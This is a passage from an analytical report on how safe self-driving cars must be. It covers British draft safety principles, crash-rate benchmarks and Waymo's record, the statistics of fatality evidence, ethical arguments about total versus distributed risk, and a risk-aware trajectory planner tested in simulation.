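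1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control at all times;
3. predict and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. operate only within the limits of their design; and
10. suit the territory where they drive.

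Most of these describe behaviour that an examiner could observe in a car, and the British driving-test agency has helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. For its assessment of automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

### Britain's reasons for rejecting a numerical target

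Some people had suggested a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest drivers' performance. The government declined to set one, mainly because checking whether cars met a numerical target would take too much evidence. It expects British trials to be too small and too local to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.

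That is right for deaths but less convincing for injuries. Britain had 128,000 reported casualties in 2024, or about one for every 2.7 million vehicle miles. At that rate, 27 million miles would produce ten casualties. A fleet with an 80% lower rate would expect two, and even four would be few enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national one. Five hundred taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover the distance in 13 months. A successful service could therefore collect this evidence soon after its first car is approved, though no developer could do so beforehand.

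The government also says that a fair benchmark is hard to build, because danger varies between types of road and police records are incomplete and in some areas unreliable. These problems are real, but the government can't avoid them by refusing to set a number, because the Act requires ministers to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform. The report must cover whether the vehicles have made British roads safer than they would otherwise be, which also needs a benchmark. The draft's tenth principle makes that benchmark even harder to build, because it says any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

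Another objection is that collision statistics arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. This is a good reason not to make a number the test for authorisation, but the Law Commissions, who recommended a measurable standard, expected it to be used mainly after deployment. When a self-driving car kills somebody, a regulator with a published number can show that the cars are still safer overall, or suspend them if they aren't. The draft gives the regulator only the Act's two general aims, with no figure for either.

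An investigator can apply a behavioural standard to a single event, which is an advantage over a crash rate. The car that drove into the path of the van failed to respond to a hazard, regardless of how the rest of the fleet performed. Members of the public who discussed the standard in government workshops also described careful driving by what drivers do rather than how often they crash.

The government considers that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. This inference is the weak point of the approach. A driving examiner makes a similar inference about a learner after less than an hour, and it works because people are alike. Someone who notices cyclists at ten junctions will usually notice them at the eleventh, but software may handle a thousand junctions perfectly and then fail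 to recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder. How often that happens can be measured only through miles on the road or very good simulation. A behavioural standard therefore suits the decision to authorise a vehicle, but the annual review needs a numerical standard as well.

### Building a human benchmark

To calculate how much safer a fleet is than human drivers, researchers need four numbers, which are the crashes and the miles on each side. The miles have to come from similar roads. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles only, and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there:

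benchmark = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where sᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles in area i and rᵢ is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre has a benchmark of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If the fleet has four injury crashes per million miles, it is worse than the city's average driver but better than human drivers on the same streets.

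The human benchmark depends on where it is measured. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be far too strict in San Francisco and too lenient in Phoenix. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly objected to draft EU rules that would judge automated valet parking by decades-old national data on different types of vehicle.

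The crash rates for human drivers and robotaxis also need to be in the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. A fleet that was exactly average would look 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers if it were compared with the rate for crashes.

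Unreported crashes are a bigger source of error. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor collisions to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs, to protect their insurance premiums. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human benchmark to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

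Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), adjusted the robotaxi crash count instead in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' descriptions of crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This method probably still counts somewhat too many robotaxi crashes for a fair comparison, because real people don't report every crash that a reasonable person would.

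The companies write those descriptions themselves and leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the same federal reports and found that the written description omitted the airbag deployment in at least 18% of the crashes that had one. Researchers can't reliably judge severity by counting towed vehicles either. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, largely because operators recover any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

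The hardest step is to turn an average driver into a careful one. Researchers would have to remove impaired and distracted drivers' crashes and also the miles they drove, and nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. With invented figures, suppose impaired drivers cover 5% of the miles but account for 25% of the vehicles in injury crashes. The remaining drivers' rate is then

0.75 ÷ 0.95 = 79% of the average

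and a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver would have 77% fewer than the unimpaired ones. The gap closes only slightly because sober drivers still have crashes, including those in which drunk drivers hit them. For Waymo's advantage to vanish, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below average while sharing the road with everybody else. That is hard to believe, although no one has measured it.

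### What the robotaxi record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. The table compares all its crashes over that distance, regardless of fault, with the number expected for human drivers. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the 95% intervals assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
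|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of crashes. An error in the benchmark, such as a poor estimate of unreported crashes, could move the middle row's result outside its interval. The top row includes a crash only after Waymo obtains the police report, and because the row has only three crashes, a few late reports would noticeably change its result.

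Waymo funded and carried out this analysis. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is more independent. American car insurers fund the institute, which decided for itself which crashes to count but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. The study found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the 68% reduction, calculated the same way as those in the table, is 60% to 76%.

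The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and different years, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on what researchers count. Across all four cities, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

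Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis also travel empty between customers, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes used to compare severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, rising to 44% when the vehicle had passengers. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would become roughly 72%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by just as much. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

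These results are all comparisons with the average driver, and Waymo clearly passes that test for injuries. The evidence on the no-fault standard is also strong. In the rear-end crashes that Jang classed as more severe, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Insurance claims also support this, since a claim against Waymo depends on somebody holding it liable. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, using Waymo's data over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with the newest cars. This partly meets Thatcham's proposal, but not all of those cars' drivers were competent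 and careful.

The evidence is less direct for the careful-driver standard, because a careful driver also avoids crashes that other people start. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human drivers' cars, which suggests that Waymo's cars aren't avoiding other crashes by braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. But rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and a careful driver might have prevented some of them by slowing more gradually. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator.

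### Deaths and the miles needed to count them

Deaths are so rare that even a perfect record proves little until it is very long. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be

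P(no deaths) = e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% when n is about 275 million. A fleet that has driven that far without a death can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Every death raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

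The death-free distance required also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles. At Britain's rate of 0.47, it would be about 640 million miles. Self-driving cars must therefore drive farther to show that they match human drivers in countries with safer roads.

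A fleet has to drive much further to show a definite improvement. In *Driving to Safety*, 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%. The Law Commissions mistakenly cite it as the distance needed to show 20% fewer deaths than the American average. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have about 96 deaths over that distance, with a margin of error of about 19. Showing a 20% reduction would take roughly 5 billion miles, and a fleet that really was 20% safer would still fail the test about half the time.

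Waymo's 271 million miles to June 2026 came just short of the 275 million mark. Earlier in the year, Waymo reported that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace they had probably passed 350 million by early December. But the record includes at least one death. According to *Data*, a news report on the Phoenix service, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. A regulator using the no-fault standard might leave this death out, but a fair comparison has to include it because the human rate includes deaths of every kind.

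At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about four deaths in 350 million miles. Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one so far, a fleet with the human death rate would have one death or none about one time in ten. That is some evidence that Waymo's death rate is lower than the human one, but not enough for 95% confidence. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

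The serious-injury figures are much better evidence of the fatal crash rate than the count of deaths alone. They include deaths, and they cover only about three crashes in 271 million miles. If all three had been fatal, the rate would have been 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the American death rate in *Driving to Safety*. The true number of fatal crashes is probably lower, since most serious crashes are not fatal, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few crashes.

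All these totals combine many versions of Waymo's software. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet needs more than 15 months to cover 275 million miles, and by then its engineers will have replaced the software that drove the first miles. Each update could make the cars safer or introduce a fault that wouldn't appear in the earlier record. The results also don't apply to other companies. Operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors.

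## Total harm and who bears it

Self-driving cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests, and still put some people in more danger than before. Regulators have to decide how early to allow these cars, and whether reducing total injuries is enough when some people become less safe.

### The argument for early deployment

The best-known case for allowing the cars early is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

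1. Human drivers kill a great many people, including more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016.
2. Self-driving cars that are slightly safer than the average driver would kill fewer people over the same distance.
3. The cars improve with experience, and people take decades to replace their old cars, so an early start brings forward the time when most cars are very safe.
4. Allowing the cars early therefore saves more lives in the long run than waiting until they are nearly perfect.
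5. Regulators should choose the policy under which the fewest people die.
6. They should therefore allow the cars as soon as they are slightly safer than the average driver.

Kalra and Groves tested the fourth step by modelling 500 possible futures. They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they tried, and in the long term under all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures:

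| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars cover 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first future, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035.

Very few of the 1.1 million lives come from the initial 10%. If American roads would otherwise have 40,000 deaths a year, cars that cover 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save

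40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 200 lives a year

while cars that cover 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 28,800 lives a year

Reaching the second stage one year sooner is worth as much as 144 years of the first stage. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, that an early start makes the second stage come sooner.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents a model that calculates deaths from assumptions its users supply. These assumptions cover how quickly automated vehicles spread and improve, how much more people travel because of them, and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

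The evidence since 2017 is mixed. Waymo's cars cover less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive but already have an injury-crash rate about 80% below the human benchmark. Software can evidently improve a lot in a small fleet before the public can buy the cars, which weakens the case for selling them when they are only 10% safer than human drivers. The argument about replacing old cars is stronger, because a small fleet can't replace them, however good its software.

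The fifth premise would also justify more than most supporters want. Suppose the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and killed 200 extra people a year for ten years. If using them brought the second stage forward by a year, 2,000 extra people would die but nearly 28,800 would be saved. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that such a policy puts today's road users at risk for the sake of future ones, who may never benefit if the technology fails to mature. A supporter can sensibly add a rule that the cars must never be more dangerous than human drivers, but anyone who adds it to protect today's road users has accepted that total long-run harm is not all that matters.

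Kalra's own view was more moderate than the argument. A bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, so Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving company, Nuro, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

### Fewer deaths overall, more among cyclists

Suppose self-driving cars reduce a country's road deaths from 100 a year to 80, while deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 20. The country has a million people, of whom 100,000 cycle everywhere and the rest go by car.

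| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Whole country | 100 | 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

Someone who cares only about total harm will allow the cars, because 20 fewer people die. They would still allow the cars if they gave extra weight to cyclists' deaths, unless they counted each one more than three times as much as anyone else's. So large a weight is hard to justify without already assuming that the cyclists are being treated unfairly.

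Contractualism offers such a reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together. The 30 people saved therefore can't combine their claims against a cyclist's.

The answer depends on when we compare the objections. Before the event, nobody knows who will die, so each person can object only to a change in their own risk. If the regulator allows the cars, a cyclist faces an extra risk of 1 in 10,000. If the regulator bans them, each of the other people misses out on a risk reduction of 1 in 30,000. The cyclist's objection is three times as strong, so the regulator should ban the cars.

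Changing the number of cyclists can reverse this result even if the number of deaths stays the same. With 400,000 cyclists, each would face an extra risk of 1 in 40,000, while everyone else's risk would fall by 1 in 20,000, so the regulator should allow the cars. If everybody cycled and drove in equal measure, each person's total risk would fall to 1 in 12,500 and nobody would have an objection. A regulator who reasons this way needs to know how many cyclists also travel by car.

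After the event, we compare the people who actually live or die. A cyclist killed by a self-driving car and a passenger who died because the regulator banned the cars have each lost a life, so their objections are equally strong. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such a tie, so the regulator should allow the cars, which is the same conclusion as on the total-harm view.

Both versions have a weakness. If we judge a policy after the event, a tiny risk that kills somebody counts as much as a large one, so a single death outweighs any amount of convenience for others and most driving becomes hard to justify. If we judge it before the event, a policy can be acceptable even if it sacrifices people picked at random. Suppose a developer could perfect its software by running down ten residents chosen by lottery, and this would save 30 others. Before the draw, the plan would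 lower everyone's risk, but hardly anyone would think it right. Johann Frick, who defends judging policies before the event, answers that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person. Once the ten have been chosen, nobody can justify to them the stage in which they are killed. Self-driving cars have no such stage, because nobody picks out the cyclists who will die.

Hansson puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) and earlier work, Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, although other considerations can override it. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Ordinary driving can meet this condition when people endanger one another to a similar degree and all get to travel. A cyclist who never uses a self-driving car faces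 twice the risk and gets nothing in return, and saving 30 other people does not justify imposing that risk on the cyclist.

But a regulator who bans the safer cars also owes the 30 a justification, so Hansson's principle does not settle whether to allow the cars. It is more useful for deciding what conditions to attach to their approval. The developer could make its cars pass cyclists more slowly, or pay for protected cycle lanes, until cyclists were no worse off than before. Everyone else would still get most of the benefit.

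### Risks that an average conceals

Koopman and Widen accept that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. In one of their examples, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme example, in which self-driving cars replace every human driver in America and deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. Each of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Human drivers now kill about 7,500 pedestrians of all ages a year, so children would be in much more danger than before. Koopman calls such a pattern a risk hot spot.

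The example supports two claims. The first, that the public would not accept such cars, is a prediction and almost certainly true. The second is that the cars would not be safe enough even if the public did accept them. The example supports this claim less strongly, since it is shocking partly because the deaths look so easy to prevent. One correction to the software might save all 10,000 children, so even someone who cared only about total harm would insist on it. People who care only about the total and people who also care who bears the harm would disagree only if the correction were slow or expensive.

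Better equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, can also lower a fleet's death rate enough to hide software that drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen cite a similar finding from an analysis of a driver-assistance feature. Crashes were an estimated 11% more frequent with it on than off, although the cars did much better than the American average.

Koopman and Widen share the Law Commissions' worry that a good overall record could excuse driving for which a person would be prosecuted, and they want the law to judge software by the same standard as people. Punishment can deter a manufacturer, even though the manufacturer could argue that punishing a program does not deter bad driving the way punishing a person does.

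Koopman proposes replacing the single total with a set of minimum requirements. A car must meet every one, however well it does on the others. They include no more harm overall than human drivers cause, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no unjustified breaking of traffic laws. These requirements are limits rather than weights, and they have the same drawback as other limits. A requirement that no group's risk may rise at all could block a change that saved thousands of lives and killed one extra cyclist. Koopman allows for this by prohibiting only a substantial increase, but somebody must then decide what counts as substantial.

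### School buses, construction zones and emergency services

American regulators faced several such patterns in 2026. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), called on self-driving companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews.

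In an earlier paper, Koopman and Widen reported 74 incidents of this kind of interference, recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. Nobody had definitively shown that any of the incidents harmed a person.

Crash rates can easily miss these problems. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 1,000 stopped school buses, and a child steps out in one of every 10,000 such cases. The chance that the fleet has hit anyone is only about 10%, so its record will probably show no injuries from these passes. If a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine, the person it harms may be in a burning building half a mile away and won't appear in any crash report.

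NHTSA's powers over defects already suit specific failings like these, but Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not historically considered a vehicle's overall risk. Koopman points out that a fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no single fault that would justify a recall, but would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced older and better drivers. NHTSA now plans to define the skills a self-driving car must have, with tests for each, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends.

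The main objection to adding requirements is that people die while developers work to meet them. Suppose engineers in the country with the cyclists could bring cyclists' deaths back down to 10 a year, which would reduce the total to 70. If the regulator requires this before allowing the system and the work takes six months, 50 people die in that time instead of 40.

But a developer that already has permission may be in less of a hurry. Suppose it would take three years to make the same improvement after the cars went on sale. The deaths over those three years would be

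- 80 × 3 = 240 if the regulator allows the cars at once;
- 50 + 70 × 2.5 = 225 if the regulator makes the developer wait.

Waiting saves 15 lives in this example, and it saves lives whenever the developer would otherwise take more than 18 months. If the developer would have been quicker, waiting leads to more deaths. Whether extra conditions do more good than harm therefore depends on how much they speed up the work, and nobody has good figures for that. Koopman acknowledges that cars meeting all the requirements may save somewhat fewer lives at first.

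A regulator can often avoid the choice by restricting the cars only where the problem occurs. Waymo took its cars off freeways and kept driving them elsewhere. A regulator could likewise keep cars that endanger cyclists off the streets where most people cycle and lose only part of the cars' benefit.

### German, European and British rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Koopman and Widen describe the most relevant ones. Under rule 2, the authorities may license automated systems only if the systems are expected to have a positive risk balance compared with human driving. If they meet that condition, risks the technology can't avoid may be acceptable under rule 3. When a crash is unavoidable, rule 9 forbids designers from offsetting one person's life against another's or sacrificing people who take no part in automated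 driving for those who do.

Koopman and Widen suggest a way to follow rule 9. Once a car predicts that it will hurt somebody, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it must not hurt anyone who was not already in danger. For example, a car heading for a tree must not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save four passengers. Their rule is easy to state and program, but it will sometimes lead to more deaths. The commission accepted that reducing the number of people hurt might be justified in some circumstances, so rule 9 does not fully settle the hardest cases.

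The commission's rules do not clearly settle the case of the cyclists. Total deaths fall, so the cars pass rule 2. Rule 9 protects bystanders in a single crash, but the ten extra cyclists die in separate crashes that no designer intended.

A group of experts advising the European Commission was stricter in 2020. It recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls, and that self-driving cars adjust their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The doubling of cyclists' deaths violates the first recommendation.

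Britain's Law Commissions advised against transferring risk to vulnerable groups, and in its draft safety principles of 2026 the government opposes disproportionate risk to any group. Whether a group's risk is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with. The better test compares it with the group's own risk before the cars arrived, and by that test the doubled risk to cyclists is disproportionate. An assessor might instead look at each group's share of deaths, which rises from 10% to 25% for cyclists. That test gives the same answer here, but it can give the wrong answer in other cases. If the cars had saved 20 motorists and left cyclists' deaths at 10, cyclists' share would still have risen, to 12.5%, although no cyclist was worse off.

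### How one planner distributes risk

Rules like these apply to whole fleets, but a car distributes risk every time it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote software that makes this choice explicitly, and published the final version in a journal in 2023. At each moment the planner goes through four steps:

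1. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and calculates the risk that each path poses to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available.
3. It scores the paths in the best available level for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is fully valid, it scores them for risk alone.
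4. It follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, and then starts again.

If overtaking a cyclist would be too dangerous, for example, the car stays behind.

The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and p follows from the uncertainty of its predictions. H runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change the person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

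Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.7. The planner converts Δv into harm with

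H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash data on serious injuries, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. A separate version of the formula applies to pedestrians and cyclists. The formula does not include age, sex or property damage.

The risk from a possible collision changes along a path, and the planner uses its highest value. It then has to combine the risks to different people into a single score, using four of its five ethical principles. (The fifth is the maximum acceptable risk.)

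- The first is to minimise the average risk of everyone nearby.
- The equality principle adds a cost for the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- The third, called maximin, adds a cost for the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. Raising that harm to a power γ of at least 1 makes the term smaller, because such crashes are usually improbable.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules or driving a heavy vehicle.

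With a responsibility of 0.5, a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally would count for half as much as other people in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues never let responsibility reach 1, so the car always gives some weight to that pedestrian. They acknowledge that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. (Their printed formula omits the division by the number of road users. Taken literally, it could reward the car for endangering a rule-breaker, which their text rules out.)

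The equality principle has a more serious problem, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the car's passengers, a cyclist and a lorry driver each face a risk of 3 in a million on one path. A second path reduces the passengers' risk to 1 in a million and leaves the other two at 3. The average risk falls from 3 to 2.33, but the average difference between any two of the risks rises from 0 to 1.33. If the two principles have equal weight and nothing else differs, the first path scores 3 and the second 3.67. The car takes the path with the lower score, which keeps its passengers in more danger without helping anyone. It would choose the second path only if equality had less than half the weight of the average.

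### What the simulations found

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted the ethical planner's principles equally. Among each planner's 100 highest risks, the ethical planner's risks to its own car were similar to the selfish planner's, but its risks to other people were much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

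In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) repeated the tests with weights from a survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. These weights avoid the levelling down described above. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, with each person's harm scored from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Its own car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
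|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No account of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner did 56% less harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and 6% more harm to its own car. It also did about a third more harm to other motorists, whose total rose from 3.16 to 4.23, so it shifted some harm from vulnerable road users to people in other vehicles.

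The planner that minimised average risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users (1.58 against 1.50) and had the lowest total. A single serious crash can add nearly 1 to these figures, so the 0.08 difference means little. In these tests, nearly all of the improvement over the selfish planner came from counting other people's risk at all, and the extra fairness principles added very little. Used alone, maximin, which is meant to protect whoever is worst off, did more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising average risk did. Because maximin ignores probability, it can steer a car away from a severe but very unlikely crash and towards a likelier one.

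The absolute figures are a poor guide to real roads because many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car. Because those road users did not react, neither study tested the responsibility principle. At the time of the 2023 publication, the Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, had validated it only in simulation and was planning road tests (TUM, 2023).

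*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a published comment by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), criticised the choice of principles. According to a later paper's summary of the debate, the objection is that some principles had been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. The table supports the second point, since the equality-only planner protected vulnerable road users best but did 36% more harm overall than the planner that used only the average.

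The later paper, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), argues that the planner assesses risk only from the car's side. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show that the move is safe, but the other driver can't predict it. This criticism is fair. However, the planner's harm formula calculates the harm to each side separately, so the paper goes too far in adding that the planner also ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt.

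Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise risk as estimated from its own car's perspective, from other road users' perspectives, or from both. Compared with using only the car's perspective, combining the two reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. Using only the other road users' perspectives produced the highest total risk, because the car took on so much itself. The researchers had to set other road users' uncertainty about the car by hand, and they measured modelled risk, not crashes, so the percentages are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

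All these planners depend on the probabilities the software gives them. If a car's cameras often miss cyclists at dusk, the software will underestimate p for them, and even a planner with fair weights will pass too close. Regulators can detect this only by counting harm to each group separately, which requires data from a lot of driving. If self-driving cars made up 1% of the traffic in the country with the cyclists, a doubling of cyclists' deaths would mean one death every five years instead of one every ten. Regulators would find the problem much sooner by counting injuries and near misses.

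## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A minister, a committee of engineers, a court or the manufacturer can each decide how much risk a self-driving car may pose, and they answer to different people. Britain's decision is the easiest to follow, because the government has published almost every step of it.

### Britain's standard, from the Law Commissions to Parliament

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles. The commissions could only make recommendations. After three rounds of consultation, they concluded that how safe the cars should be is a "political question, best taken by ministers", because the answer depends on which risks the public will accept. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish advocates, agreed that politicians should decide and be accountable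 for the result. Two insurers also agreed, but wanted specialists to advise the politicians. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA thought countries should agree on tests and then each decide which results were good enough.

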